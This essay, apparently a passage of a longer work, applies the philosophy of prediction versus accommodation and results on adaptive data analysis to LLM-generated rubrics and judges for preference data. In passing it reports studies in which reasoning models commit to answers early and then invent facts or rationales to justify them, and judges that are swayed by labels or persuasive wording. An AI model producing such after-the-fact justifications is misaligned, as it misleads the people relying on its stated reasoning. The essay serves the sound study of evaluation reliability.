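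But a hypothesis can be fitted to awkward data without being a fudge. In 1845 and 1846, John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier explained irregularities in the orbit of Uranus by proposing an undiscovered planet nearby. They too were rescuing a theory, Newton's, from data that seemed to contradict it. But their hypothesis agreed with everything else astronomers believed about planets, and astronomers could test it by pointing a telescope at the sky. They did, and found Neptune. Since the motive was the same as in the phlogiston case, nobody could have used the motive alone to decide which hypothesis to trust.

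### Tests that a false claim would fail

Deborah Mayo's account explains why some hypotheses built to fit the data are well supported and others are not. She calls a test of a claim severe to the extent that the claim would probably have failed it if it were false. New predictions often provide severe tests because a false theory is unlikely to get a surprising result right. But a test can be severe even when the theorist used the same data to build the theory.

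Mayo gives the example of a list of one class's scores on the SAT, an American university entrance test. Someone calculates the average and hypothesizes that this is the class's mean score. The hypothesis was bound to fit, whatever the scores were. But it was not bound to fit whether or not it was true, since a wrong figure for the class's mean would have disagreed with the scores. Mayo argues that Giere's case against accommodated evidence confuses these two senses of being bound to fit. Whether a hypothesis could fit the scores and still be false depends on what it is about. If someone offered the same figure as the mean for all students in the country, it would match the class's scores equally well and could easily be false.

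A study of child-rearing illustrates a weak test. The researchers compared many early experiences, such as nursing, weaning and toilet training, with many later traits, such as nail-biting and adjustment to school. They found some high correlations, but with so many comparisons, some would probably have looked impressive even if no early experience had any effect. Picking out the strongest correlation and then proposing a hypothesis to match does not severely test the hypothesis, because the search would probably have produced one like it anyway.

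Hitchcock and Sober object that Mayo uses different standards in these two examples. With the SAT scores, she asks whether this particular hypothesis would have fitted if it were false, while with the correlations she asks whether the whole procedure was likely to produce a fitting hypothesis by chance. Mayo accepts that she has two versions of the definition but maintains that both express a single idea. Even if she is right, anyone applying the idea has to decide how much of the search to count as part of the test, and readers of a published result may not be able to tell how many other comparisons the researchers tried.

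The eclipse of 1919 is a harder case. Einstein's theory implied that the sun would deflect starlight by 1.75 arcseconds. British expeditions to Brazil and the island of Príncipe each obtained a result that supported it, but another set of images from Brazil seemed to contradict it. The astronomers rejected those images on the grounds that the sun's heat had damaged a mirror. Mayo argues that this explanation had passed a severe test, even though the astronomers built it from the evidence it was meant to explain and it could look like an excuse to protect a favoured theory. On her view, the severity of the test depends on whether they would have found the same signs of damage in a sound mirror. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Hudson disagreed, arguing from historical evidence that there was legitimate reason to doubt the astronomers' explanation. Mayo replies that the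 images were suspect enough to discard anyway.

### Supporting a version without supporting the core

Many theories have a core claim that leaves open certain quantities, known as free parameters. Scientists use data to set these parameters, which produces a specific version of the theory. Worrall's mature position is that data used in this way support the specific version only if there is independent reason to believe the core, and that they typically provide no support for the core itself.

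His example is the wave theory of light. When light from a sodium lamp passes through two narrow slits, it makes alternating bright and dark bands on a screen. In the usual approximation, the distance s between neighbouring bright bands is:

$$s=\frac{\lambda L}{d}$$

L is the distance from the slits to the screen, d is the distance between the slits, and λ is the wavelength of the light. The core claim that light is a wave does not determine the wavelength of sodium light. A physicist who measures s can calculate it, but any other spacing would have led to a different wavelength. So someone who already accepts the wave theory can learn a lot about sodium light from the measured spacing, but it gives someone who doubts the theory no reason to change their mind. (The presence of alternating bands does support the theory, because the theory predicts them for a wide range of wavelengths.) Once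 the physicist has fixed the wavelength, they can use it to predict the result of a different experiment, such as one with a single slit. If that prediction succeeds, it supports both the specific version of the theory and its core claim.

A simple calculation based on an argument of Howson's leads to much the same conclusion. Suppose two rival frameworks are equally probable to start with. One implies a particular result. The other has a parameter with ten equally likely values, one of which implies the result while the other nine rule it out. After seeing the result, a supporter of the flexible framework can choose the value that implies it. But that version had only a tenth of the framework's initial probability, so the rival framework is now ten times as probable. The calculation doesn't depend on when anyone learned of the result or what they intended, which is why Howson regards the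 apparent advantage of prediction as an effect of unequal starting probabilities.

Worrall applies the same reasoning to planets that seem to move backwards across the sky for a time. If the earth and the other planets all go round the sun, we should expect this whenever one overtakes another. Ptolemy's followers could reproduce the motion only by giving each planet an extra circle and adjusting it to match what they saw. Astronomers had known about the backward motion for centuries, yet it supports Copernicus's core claim and not Ptolemy's.

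On this view, what matters is whether the theorist needed the evidence to reach the theory, not whether they actually used it. Schindler notes that this is incompatible with Worrall's other formulation, which is about what went into the construction of the theory, although Worrall presents the two as a single account. Whether a theory has a free parameter for the evidence doesn't depend on what its author did. The version about parameters seems better, since it explains why it was reasonable to worry about use of the evidence and why that worry is sometimes misplaced. It is easiest to apply where a theory has clearly marked parameters, as in optics. In a looser theory, people may disagree about which parts belong to the core.

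### A case for accommodation

All these arguments assume the data are genuine. Dellsén does not, and argues that accommodated data are, other things being equal, more likely to be genuine than predicted data. A scientist who has already published a hypothesis has a motive to invent or distort data that will confirm it. If the data came first, the scientist could not have faked them to suit a hypothesis that did not exist yet, and had no need to, being free to adjust the hypothesis instead.

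To show that this carries over to the hypothesis, Dellsén uses a rule for updating beliefs on uncertain evidence, which is due to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey:

$$P_{new}(H)=P_{old}(H\mid D)\,P_{new}(D)+P_{old}(H\mid\neg D)\,P_{new}(\neg D)$$

Suppose a hypothesis would have a probability of 0.8 if the reported data were certainly accurate and 0.2 if they were certainly not. If accommodated data have a 98 per cent chance of being accurate, the hypothesis has a probability of 0.788. If predicted data have a 90 per cent chance, its probability is 0.74. These figures are illustrative, and the gap between 98 and 90 per cent is probably larger than the real one. In the surveys that Dellsén cites, about 2 per cent of scientists admitted to having fabricated, falsified or modified data, and 14 per cent claimed to know of colleagues who had. Some distortion is unintentional. After the French physicist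 René Blondlot announced a new kind of radiation in 1903, more than forty other scientists reported seeing its effects, but the radiation did not exist.

Some famous predictions have raised this kind of suspicion. Gregor Mendel's laws of inheritance predict a ratio of three to one for certain traits in peas, and Mendel reported 3.01 to one. In 1936 the statistician R. A. Fisher concluded that someone had falsified most of the data to match Mendel's expectations, though he suspected an assistant rather than Mendel.

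Dellsén's argument is sound but limited, and it depends more on the order of events than his definitions suggest. He defines prediction by whether the scientist designed the hypothesis to fit the data. By that definition, general relativity predicted the orbit of Mercury, yet nobody could have faked the nineteenth-century observations to support Einstein's theory. The risk of fraud arises when people collect data after the hypothesis is known, and it is smaller when they don't care whether the hypothesis succeeds. Dellsén notes that the advantage nearly vanishes for scientists who gathered the data themselves and know the data are genuine.

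Dellsén does not conclude that accommodation is better overall. Predicted evidence may still be a sign of a reliable method, as Maher argued, and in most cases both considerations apply, with no obvious way to tell which is stronger. If someone already knows how reliable the method is but cannot be sure of the data, accommodation has the advantage. Dellsén suggests that this balance may explain why historians have often found no preference for prediction among scientists.

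Schindler asked 214 natural scientists, 278 social scientists and 86 philosophers of science whether a theory is better supported by known phenomena that it explains or by new phenomena that it correctly predicts. Among both the natural scientists and the philosophers, 54.7 per cent chose new phenomena. Among the social scientists, 36.4 per cent chose new phenomena and 42.5 per cent said that both kinds count the same. He did not specify how the theory had come to explain the known phenomena, so some of those who preferred prediction may have been guarding against fudging, as a weak predictivist would, without believing that prediction matters in itself.

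Syrjänen accepts that overfitting, fudging and hunting for correlations are real dangers, but denies that they justify a general preference for new predictions. He argues that predictions have problems of their own and that any advantage they have is modest, so a theory without that advantage can often compensate by accommodating more evidence. Building on Worrall, he proposes judging how well the theory itself predicts, regardless of what its author knew. On his account, a theory predicts a result if the result follows from its claims and suitable background assumptions, and accommodates it if someone has to add the result separately. The bending of starlight would then support general relativity equally whether Einstein published before or after the 1919 eclipse.

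## Is a rubric fitted to a known pair a test or an accommodation?

Roger White says a theory accommodates a fact if the theorist constructed it to imply that fact, and predicts the fact if not. Pizzochero and Ratti (2026), in *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?*, adapt these definitions to trained models. Training selects one setting of a model's parameters from all those its design allows, much as White imagines a theorist picking a theory off a library shelf. A correct output is an accommodation if training selected the model to give that output for that input, and a prediction otherwise.

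A rubric doesn't imply a verdict until a judge applies it, so the definitions have to be adjusted to say that the rubric and the judge together accommodate or predict a label.

### Success on familiar material

If the definitions are taken literally, every correct output on an unseen input is a prediction. Pizzochero and Ratti think this is too generous and use a small experiment to explain why. They trained a network to recognise breast cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes, using small patches of tissue images from one Dutch hospital. They measured its performance by AUC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen cancerous patch a higher score than a randomly chosen patch without cancer. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The network's AUC was 0.98 on held-out slides from the same hospital and 0.94 on 34,904 patches from a second hospital, which prepares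 and stains its slides differently.

Pizzochero and Ratti argue that training selects a model for patterns, not for individual images. Held-out slides from the first hospital have the same staining and signs of cancer as the training slides, so the two count correct answers on them as accommodations. Patches from the second hospital share only the signs of cancer, so correct answers on them mix accommodation and prediction, though accommodation still dominates. On a scale from 0 (the patch coincides with training patches in the network's internal representation) to 1 (it has nothing in common with them), the median was 0.11 for patches the network classified correctly and 0.19 for those it got wrong.

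The first result seems to be more than a pure accommodation, because the held-out labels had no influence on training and a network that had merely memorised its training patches would have failed on new ones. The 0.98 is good evidence that the network works on that hospital's slides, but weaker evidence that it recognises cancer, because a network that relied on the hospital's staining could have done just as well. Mayo's class average has the same limitation, since the scores support a claim about the class but not about the country.

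### Classifying the rubrics

A label-aware rubric accommodates the label of its own pair. *Support Vector Rubrics* asks its writer to note why each criterion "explains the preference gap". If the finished rubric favours the preferred answer, the writer has done what the prompt asked. The same applies to the longer ranked lists that Liu and colleagues sometimes use, because their writer has seen the whole order.

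A rubric written from the prompt alone can predict the label, although later selection can hide how often it succeeds. When Liu and Wang checked such rubrics against the labels, the rubrics had predicted the label correctly for 73.2 per cent of the pairs. About three-quarters of the failures ranked the two answers the wrong way round, and most of the rest were ties. Liu and Wang then discarded the failures, which is why every remaining rubric agreed with its label.

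A rubric written with both answers in view but without the label is harder to classify as a test or an accommodation. The writer cannot have fitted the rubric to a label it didn't have. But if the writer first formed its own preference between the answers, as Jia and colleagues warn it may, the rubric accommodates that preference. If the preference matches the label, that is evidence that the writer can recognise good answers, but only indirect evidence for the criteria.

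Liu and colleagues' trained rubric writer reads only the prompt, so if its rubric for a new prompt leads the judge to the preferred answer, the result counts as a prediction. Their trained writer and judge averaged 70.1 across ten tests, compared with 57.7 when the untrained model did both jobs. Training changed the judge as well as the writer, so better rubrics may account for only part of the gain. By Pizzochero and Ratti's reasoning, some of the success is accommodation, because the training data and several of the tests contain similar prompts with checkable instructions.

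### Verdicts that come before their reasons

It is hard to tell whether a label-blind writer has already picked a winner. Asking for the criteria first doesn't settle this because, as Singh (2026) points out in *Evidence Lock Before Commitment*, the order in which a reasoning model writes things down does not reveal the order in which it decided them. The probabilities that a judge assigns to its possible verdicts don't help either. According to *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), a judge that reasons in text has already decided by the time it reaches the verdict, and the verdict only copies that decision.

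Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, could often tell from a reasoning model's internal activity whether it would use an outside tool, sometimes before it had written any reasoning. When they altered that activity to push the model towards the other choice, its behaviour changed in 7 to 79 per cent of examples, depending on the model and the test. The written reasoning often justified the new choice. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) found similar early commitment in models answering questions. Models pushed towards a wrong answer sometimes invented facts to support it, or stated true facts that did not lead to it. Neither study involved rubrics, but a rubric writer that favours one answer from the start could likewise produce criteria to justify it.

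Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, asked five small open models to judge which of two summaries of a document was better. In most trials the summaries were paraphrases of each other, so neither deserved to win. Labels attributed one summary to a language model and the other to older summarising software. The researchers first gave the judges false labels, then revealed the true ones. Judges that gave only a verdict and a short explanation changed the verdict in 76 to 85 per cent of cases. When told to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, they changed it almost as often, in 76 to 82 per cent of cases. The figure fell to between 5 and 22 per cent when judges had to write notes with supporting quotations first and then score the summaries from those notes alone.

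Explanations also changed substantially when the verdict did not, though a reworded explanation may be just as honest. The study covers only summaries and gives no confidence intervals. Its labels named each summary's supposed author, so the results don't measure how strongly a judge would respond to being told the winner.

Judges do worse when they work from notes. Singh collected 24,000 judgments from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 under several procedures. In one, a first call listed evidence about two answers, and a second call chose between them without seeing the answers themselves. Agreement with human preferences was 4 to 6 percentage points lower than when a single call listed the evidence and gave the verdict. The verdict was also more likely to change when the answers swapped places. Notes can omit whatever matters most, and the second call could not recover it.

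A correct verdict can come with the wrong reasons. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) compared two judge models that each agreed with human preferences on about 74 per cent of pairs in one dataset. A third model checked their explanations against reference explanations. Among correct verdicts, the explanation missed the main reason 40 per cent of the time for the first judge and 59 per cent for the second. Each judge was then used to train a policy. Rewards rose in both runs, but on outside tests the policy trained with the first judge improved and the one trained with the second became much worse. With only two judges, something other than their explanations could have caused the difference.

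Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, give an example in which a user wants advertisements of at most 100 characters. Two OpenAI models, o3 and o3-mini, both choose the answer that human annotators preferred. o3 points out that the other answer exceeds the limit. o3-mini cites a heading in the preferred answer that describes its advertisements as under 100 characters, but does not check their length. A filter that checks only the verdict would accept both explanations.

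### What passing the consistency filter proves

How much a pass proves depends on how often bad rubrics also pass. Call a rubric valid (V) if its criteria state what really makes one answer better, and irrelevant (I) if they have no bearing on quality. Bayes' rule gives the odds after a pass:

$$\frac{P(V\mid \text{pass})}{P(I\mid \text{pass})}=\frac{P(V)}{P(I)}\times\frac{P(\text{pass}\mid V)}{P(\text{pass}\mid I)}$$

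Nobody has measured these pass rates for current systems, so the figures are assumptions. Suppose valid rubrics pass 90 per cent of the time, failing when the judge misapplies them or the label is wrong. An irrelevant rubric whose writer doesn't know the label should favour the winner, and so pass, about half the time. If valid and irrelevant rubrics are equally common to begin with, a rubric that passes has a 64 per cent chance of being valid.

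A rubric writer that knows which answer won can look for something that answer does better, whether or not it matters. If irrelevant rubrics then pass 85 per cent of the time, the chance that a passing rubric is valid is only 51 per cent, so the filter provides almost no information.

Repeated attempts weaken the filter in much the same way. If each irrelevant rubric has an even chance of passing, at least one out of five will pass 97 per cent of the time. The guided revisions in *Auto-Rubric as Reward* may be even more likely to produce a rubric that passes than five independent guesses. The paper calls its check a "weak safeguard" against errors that reinforce themselves.

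| Test, with assumed pass rates | Valid rubric passes | Irrelevant rubric passes | Chance that a passing rubric is valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pair, writer does not know the label | 90% | 50% | 64% |
| One pair, writer knows the label | 90% | 85% | 51% |
| One pair, best of five attempts without the label | almost 100% | 97% | 51% |
| Five independent held-out pairs, at least four right | 92% | 19% | 83% |
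| Five independent held-out pairs, all right | 59% | 3% | 95% |

Five held-out pairs are much more informative because an irrelevant rubric would have to pick the better answer by chance every time. But requiring all five verdicts to be right would also reject about two in five valid rubrics, so a developer might prefer to accept four correct verdicts. A rubric written for one prompt would need five new pairs of answers to that prompt.

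The pairs must also be independent, in that they don't share an incidental feature that lets an invalid criterion pick the winner. Suppose the better answers are usually shorter, so that "is concise" picks the winner in 80 per cent of new pairs even though brevity has nothing to do with their quality. Passing all five pairs would then raise the chance of validity from 50 to only 64 per cent, the same as passing one pair on which brevity had an even chance of picking the winner. The held-out slides from the first hospital have the same weakness, since they share the staining of the training slides.

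There is some evidence that irrelevant rubrics could often pass. Singh's judges agreed with human preferences about 75 per cent of the time without any rubric, so a judge that ignored the rubric and relied on its own opinion would pass even a blank one about three times in four. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) describes a subtler problem, in which the rubric doesn't determine which answer wins and the judge supplies the missing priority without stating it. Suppose a rubric for the rice question asks only for a safe time limit and advice on reheating, with no weights. Answer A meets the first criterion and B meets the second. A judge that picks A is right, but its decision to put safety first did not come from the rubric.

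Persuasive wording could help a bad rubric pass too. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026), 14 judges rejected wrong answers about 13 percentage points less often when a plausible explanation came with them. In *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025), GPT-4o wrote arguments for and against the same answers, and these shifted people's judgments as well as models'. Both studies concern arguments about particular answers rather than rubrics, so they make it plausible that irrelevant rubrics pass at a high rate, but they don't measure that rate.

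A system's overall pass rate doesn't establish how many of its rubrics are valid either. In *Auto-Rubric as Reward*, about 87 per cent of rubrics passed at the first attempt. If valid rubrics pass 90 per cent of the time and irrelevant ones 50 per cent, more than nine in ten of the rubrics must have been valid. If irrelevant ones pass 85 per cent of the time, the same result means only four in ten were.

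### A fitted rubric can still be right

A writer who knows that answer A won may still write an excellent criterion for the rice question, such as "gives a safe time limit". The criterion's agreement with the label deserves little weight because the writer knew the label, but the criterion can still be true, and there may be better evidence for it. Pizzochero and Ratti make a similar point about general relativity. Einstein chose the theory partly on principles that did not come from the data, and those principles support part of what it implies about starlight. What we know about bacteria likewise supports the time limit criterion, whichever answer the annotator preferred.

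Knowing which answer was labelled better can help a writer who might otherwise pick the worse answer and invent reasons for it. Lai and colleagues trained a judge to match reference explanations, many of which another model had written after seeing the label. On pairs where the reference explanations came from human reviews, the trained judge missed the main reason in 29 per cent of its correct verdicts, down from 40 per cent before training. Rewarding the same starting model only for correct verdicts raised the figure to 47 per cent. The model that prepared the references also graded the explanations, so part of the improvement may reflect its own preferences. Still, the result suggests that explanations fitted to a label can teach a judge something that the label alone does not.

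Liu and Wang compared machine-written criteria with ones that experts wrote from the prompt alone. The model that Liu and colleagues trained on label-aware rubrics recovered 29 per cent of the experts' criteria for chat prompts, close to the 31 per cent for Liu and Wang's model. But only 20 per cent of the criteria it produced matched any expert's, compared with 37.5 per cent for Liu and Wang's. Some of the unmatched criteria may be irrelevant, but others may be sound requirements that the experts had no reason to write because they hadn't seen the answers, such as the rule that a summary must not break off mid-sentence.

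## How far can agreement with known preferences overstate a rubric's accuracy?

A rubric can easily reproduce the label of one pair, but reproducing the labels of 75 per cent of 2,000 pairs is much harder. If those pairs helped to shape the rubric, though, its agreement with the labels will probably be lower on new pairs. The size of the drop depends mainly on the number of pairs and how much information from them was used in the search for a rubric.

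### Fitting the noise

Most data contain random error. An annotator may misread an answer or click the wrong button, so a rubric that agrees with every label has matched some mistakes. In *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, Hitchcock and Sober (2004) trace the weakness of accommodation, which means building a theory to fit known data, to the risk of fitting such error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts their example of two scientists with the same data. Penny Predictor builds a theory from the first part of the data and accurately predicts the rest, while Annie Accommodator builds hers from all of it. If we know nothing else about the two theories, we have some reason to trust Penny's more, because if she had fitted the noise in the first part, her theory would probably have done badly on the second.

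If we can examine the theories themselves, there may be a more direct way to detect overfitting. In 1973 the statistician Hirotugu Akaike showed how to estimate the accuracy of a model's predictions from its fit to existing data:

$$\text{score}(M)=\log P(\text{data}\mid L(M))-k$$

A model M here is a family of hypotheses, such as all straight lines. L(M) is the member that fits the data best, and k is the number of adjustable parameters. A family with more parameters contains more curves, so its best member can fit the noise more closely. The formula compensates by deducting one point per parameter. Suppose the data have a log probability of −104 under the best straight line and −103 under the best cubic. The line has two parameters and scores −106, while the cubic has four and scores −107. The line should therefore predict better, even though it fits the data less closely.

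If Penny and Annie propose the same theory, or if we can calculate and compare their scores, Hitchcock and Sober think it no longer matters who had seen the data. They suggest that accommodation, which means building a theory to fit data already seen, is a bad method only when it fails to guard against overfitting.

For rubrics, it is hard to decide what to count as a parameter. A developer who tunes the weights of eight criteria to the labels has adjusted eight numbers, but choosing the criteria also involves fitting, and Akaike's formula has no term for that. *Simplicity and the Sub-Family Problem for Model Selection* (Fatollahi and Alishahi, 2022) discusses a similar loophole, which Malcolm Forster and Sober identified in 1994. Someone can take the best-fitting cubic and declare it a model with no other members. That model has no adjustable parameters, so it receives no penalty and scores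 better than every other polynomial up to that degree.

Forster and Sober compared this score to a reading from a kitchen scale after someone has tossed a coin and added 10 kilograms for heads or subtracted 10 for tails. Such readings are right on average, but anyone who saw the coin land heads knows that the reading is too high. Fatollahi and Alishahi object that the same diagnosis would count against the cubic even if a theory had suggested it beforehand, in which case its excellent fit would be strong evidence. They conclude that trading fit against simplicity is reliable only among models we had reason to consider independently of the data. Adding many candidates without such a reason causes the same problem, even if nobody built any of them to fit the data.

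If the writer picked the criterion "is concise" from hundreds of differences between two answers because it favoured the winner, it resembles the cubic that someone relabelled as a model, even though it looks simple and has no numbers to tune. "Gives a safe time limit" is more like the cubic that a theory suggested, because it has support apart from the preference label.

Votsis, in *Objectivity in Confirmation*, quotes Hitchcock and Sober: "Accommodation is easy." Fitting criteria to known preferences is particularly easy when every pair has its own rubric. A set of 3,000 pairs then has 3,000 rubrics, which could agree with every label even if the labels were random, much as a curve with 3,000 parameters can pass through 3,000 points.

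A single rubric for the whole collection has far less freedom to fit the labels, because the same criteria must work for rice storage and for advertisements. If coin tosses decided the labels of 2,000 pairs, a rubric fixed in advance would have less than a one in 10^108 chance of agreeing with at least 75 per cent of them. Even a developer who tried a billion billion such rubrics would almost certainly not find one that did so well. Agreement that high must therefore reflect some real regularity in the labels, though it could be a bias, such as a preference for long answers.

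### When earlier results guide later choices

In 1983 the statistician David Freedman simulated 100 observations of an outcome and 50 possible explanatory variables, all random noise. A regression on all 50 variables showed nothing remarkable. Freedman then kept the 15 that looked most promising and ran a second regression on the same observations. Six of the 15 passed the usual 5 per cent test of significance, and the regression as a whole looked highly significant. The second regression would have been sound if Freedman had chosen the 15 variables without looking at the data.

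Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, explain in general terms why such procedures fail. They describe an analysis as a series of steps, each of which uses the dataset and the results of earlier steps. A standard guarantee treats the earlier results as fixed and limits the probability that a randomly drawn dataset will give a misleading answer to a question chosen without reference to it. But the earlier results come from the same dataset, and they may lead the analyst to a question on which that dataset is misleading.

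For a rubric fixed in advance and tested on n pairs, the standard guarantee is:

$$P(\text{measured accuracy}-\text{true accuracy}\geq\tau)\leq e^{-2n\tau^{2}}$$

The true accuracy is the rubric's accuracy on new pairs of the same kind, and τ is the size of the overstatement. With 2,000 pairs, there is at most a 5 per cent chance that the measured accuracy is too high by 2.7 percentage points or more. If the developer lists 1,000 rubrics in advance and reports the best, allowing for error in any of the 1,000 measurements raises this margin to 5 points. But if each result influences what the developer tries next, the developer cannot list the rubrics in advance.

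A simple example shows how much difference this can make. Suppose coin tosses again decide the labels of 2,000 pairs, so no rubric can be right more than half the time on new pairs. A developer generates 400 rules that each pick an answer from every pair at random. The developer learns only whether each rule agreed with more than half of the labels, keeps the 200 or so that passed, and lets them vote on each pair.

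The accuracy of a random rule has a standard deviation of about 1.1 points. The rules that beat 50 per cent do so by 0.8 standard deviations on average, so the kept rules have an average accuracy of about 50.9 per cent. On any given pair, we should therefore expect 101.8 of the 200 votes to match the label, with a standard deviation of about 7.1. By the normal approximation, the chance that the majority matches the label is:

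$$\Phi\left(\frac{101.8-100}{7.1}\right)=\Phi(0.25)\approx 0.60$$

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The vote agrees with about 60 per cent of the labels but would score 50 per cent on new pairs. For a rule fixed in advance, 60 per cent agreement would be almost nine standard deviations above chance.

Picking the best of the 400 rules would give a measured accuracy of only about 53 per cent. The vote scores higher because each kept rule agrees slightly too often with these particular labels, and voting adds up these small advantages. When the overstatement is small, it is roughly √(k/n)/π, where k is the number of kept rules and n is the number of pairs. Ten times as many pairs would reduce it from 10 points to about 3.

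Developers can make the same mistake at many points when building a rubric. They might use one set of pairs to choose the criteria, tune the weights, compare judges and decide when to stop. Dwork and colleagues list checking a stopping condition among the common ways people reuse data they had set aside for testing.

### Counting what the search has learned

One way to limit the damage is to count how many rubrics the search could have produced. If the developer receives b yes-or-no answers, there are at most 2^b possible sequences of answers, and each sequence leads to one rubric. (This assumes that any random choices were settled in advance.) Dwork and colleagues add up the chances of error across all the possible outcomes, which for rubrics gives:

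$$P(\text{overstatement}\geq\tau)\leq 2^{b}\,e^{-2n\tau^{2}}$$

This is called a description-length bound because b is the number of bits needed to write down the earlier results. It holds no matter how the developer chooses each question. The table gives the bound on the overstatement, and the chance that the actual overstatement is larger is at most 5 per cent.

| How the developer chose the rubric | 100 pairs | 2,000 pairs | 20,000 pairs |
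|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed in advance | 12 points | 2.7 points | 0.9 points |
| Best of 1,000 listed in advance | 22 points | 5.0 points | 1.6 points |
| After 100 yes-or-no answers | no useful limit | 13 points | 4.3 points |
| After 400 yes-or-no answers | no useful limit | 26 points | 8.4 points |
| After 1,000 yes-or-no answers | no useful limit | 42 points | 13 points |

These figures are upper bounds, and most searches will stay well below them. The voting example used 400 yes-or-no answers and overstated accuracy by 10 points, while the bound was 26. The column for 100 pairs is relevant to *Auto-Rubric as Reward*, which can build its shared rubric from as few as 100 pairs. Even if that rubric had been fixed beforehand, its agreement with 100 labels could easily be several points above its true accuracy.

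The same formula gives a smaller allowance for short rubrics that a developer can reuse for many prompts. If a rubric must consist of any five criteria from a fixed menu of 40, there are about 658,000 possible rubrics, so specifying one takes a little over 19 bits. With 2,000 pairs, the allowance is 6.4 points, no matter how many times the developer checked the labels. A rubric of 100 freely written words might take roughly 600 bits, assuming one bit per character, and the allowance would then be 32 points. If every pair has its own rubric, the total description grows with the number of pairs, so collecting more pairs doesn't reduce the allowance.

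Daniel Russo and James Zou (2016), in *Controlling Bias in Adaptive Data Analysis Using Information Theory*, count only the information that the choice actually used. Applied to accuracy on n pairs, their bound is:

$$\left|\,\text{average overstatement}\,\right|\leq\sqrt{\frac{I}{2n}}$$

I is the mutual information between the chosen rubric and the measured accuracies of all the candidates. It measures how much the choice depended on those accuracies, in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Suppose a developer has 1,000 rubrics and 2,000 pairs. If the developer picks a rubric by reading the text and ignores the scores, I is zero and there is no bias on average. If the developer picks by score alone, I is at most 6.9, and the average overstatement is at most 4.2 points. Most real choices fall between these two cases. A developer who looks at the scores but chooses a well-motivated rubric over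 one that scored slightly higher uses less of the information in the scores than one who simply picks the top scorer.

Russo and Zou's bound applies to the average, so it cannot rule out an occasional large error. Dwork and colleagues point out that low mutual information does not guarantee that bad outcomes are extremely rare, so they introduce a stricter measure, max-information. It is based on the largest factor by which seeing a result could raise the probability of any particular dataset.

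### Hiding the answers from the search

Another approach is to restrict what the developer can find out about the held-out data. The Thresholdout algorithm of Dwork and colleagues does this so that a developer can check many ideas against the same data, and it could be applied to rubrics.

1. The developer divides the labelled pairs into a training set, which is open to any use, and a holdout set, which only the algorithm can read. The developer also chooses a threshold, a noise level and a budget.
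2. When the developer submits a rubric, the algorithm calculates its accuracy on both sets. It then checks whether the difference is larger than the threshold, to which it has added random noise.
3. If the difference is smaller, the algorithm returns the training accuracy, which the developer could already calculate. The developer learns only that the two figures are close.
4. If the difference is larger, the algorithm returns the holdout accuracy with some noise added. It deducts one from the budget, draws new noise for the threshold, and stops answering altogether when the budget runs out.

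The noise provides differential privacy, which Dwork and colleagues borrowed from research on protecting personal data. Changing any one pair in the holdout set barely changes the probabilities of the algorithm's replies, so the developer cannot use the replies to learn the quirks of individual labels. In the voting example, a random rule would score close to 50 per cent on both sets. With a suitable threshold, the algorithm would nearly always return the training figure, and the developer would learn almost nothing about the holdout labels. If the developer then submitted the vote itself, it would score noticeably higher on the training pairs, at 60 per cent, than on the holdout, at 50 per cent.

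Honest submissions are cheap under this scheme. The number of rubrics that a developer can check may grow exponentially with the size of the holdout set, as long as few of them overfit. But the guarantees require a lot of data. One of the sufficient conditions that Dwork and colleagues derive is:

$$n\geq\max\left\{\frac{2B}{\sigma\tau},\ \frac{\ln(6/\beta)}{\tau^{2}}\right\}$$

B is the budget, σ sets the scale of the noise, τ is the error the developer will tolerate, and β is the probability of exceeding that error for any one rubric. With a tolerance of 5 points, a β of 5 per cent and a noise scale of 2 points, a holdout of 2,000 pairs allows a budget of one. The noise on the comparison with the threshold is four times as large as the noise on the returned accuracy, so it would hide the small differences that matter in rubric development. The algorithm may do better in practice than this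 worst-case condition implies, but its formal guarantee is of little use with so few pairs.

In *The Ladder*, Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt (2015) used a vote like the one above to show how an entrant in a machine learning competition could climb the leaderboard without learning anything about the task. Entrants in these competitions can submit many times and see their score after each attempt. Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, keeps track of the best score so far. If a new submission beats that score by at least a fixed step, the leaderboard shows the new score, rounded to a multiple of the step. Otherwise, it shows the old best score again.

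Suppose the Ladder starts at 50 per cent and uses steps of 4 points. With 2,000 pairs, only about one random rule in 6,000 would beat the starting score by that much, so a developer who tried 400 would probably learn nothing. The best score can also rise only a limited number of times before it reaches 100 per cent, so everything the Ladder has revealed fits in a short description. Blum and Hardt use this to prove that the error in the best score grows very slowly with the number of submissions. But the Ladder would also fail to report a real one-point improvement in a rubric. It protects the top score and gives no estimate for the other candidates, so it would not suit a search that ranks many of them in every round.

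### A search for better guidelines

Jia and colleagues ran a search of that kind to improve the general guideline their system follows when writing criteria. They scored successive versions of the guideline on about 2,000 human-labeled pairs.

The search began with a guideline written by experts. In each round, a language model added, deleted or changed criteria to produce 32 new versions, eight from each of the four best so far. A much larger model then judged all the pairs under each version. The search kept the four versions with the highest accuracy and trained the editing model to make edits like those that had produced them. A search without this training soon stopped improving.

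The editing model never sees the pairs, only the overall accuracy of each version. Jia and colleagues chose this design to reduce overfitting, and it does prevent the model from writing a criterion to suit a particular answer. But overfitting in the voting example needed even less feedback, a single yes or no for each rule. Jia and colleagues describe the 2,000 pairs as held out because the editing model cannot see them. However, the pairs were used to choose the guideline, so accuracy on them is not independent evidence that the guideline is good.

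There are 35,960 ways to choose four versions out of 32, so learning which four won provides about 15 bits per round. After ten rounds, the description-length bound would allow an overstatement of about 16 points. The full accuracies contain more information, up to about 350 bits per round, and training the editing model uses some of it.

The likely overstatement is much smaller. Suppose the search tried 1,600 versions, each with a true accuracy of 85 per cent and an independent chance error on the 2,000 pairs. The highest-scoring version would appear just under 3 points more accurate than it was. Versions of one guideline are so similar that their chance errors would be far from independent, which should reduce the figure further. However, the calculation covers only choosing the highest scorer, and a search that builds each round on the last could overstate accuracy by more.

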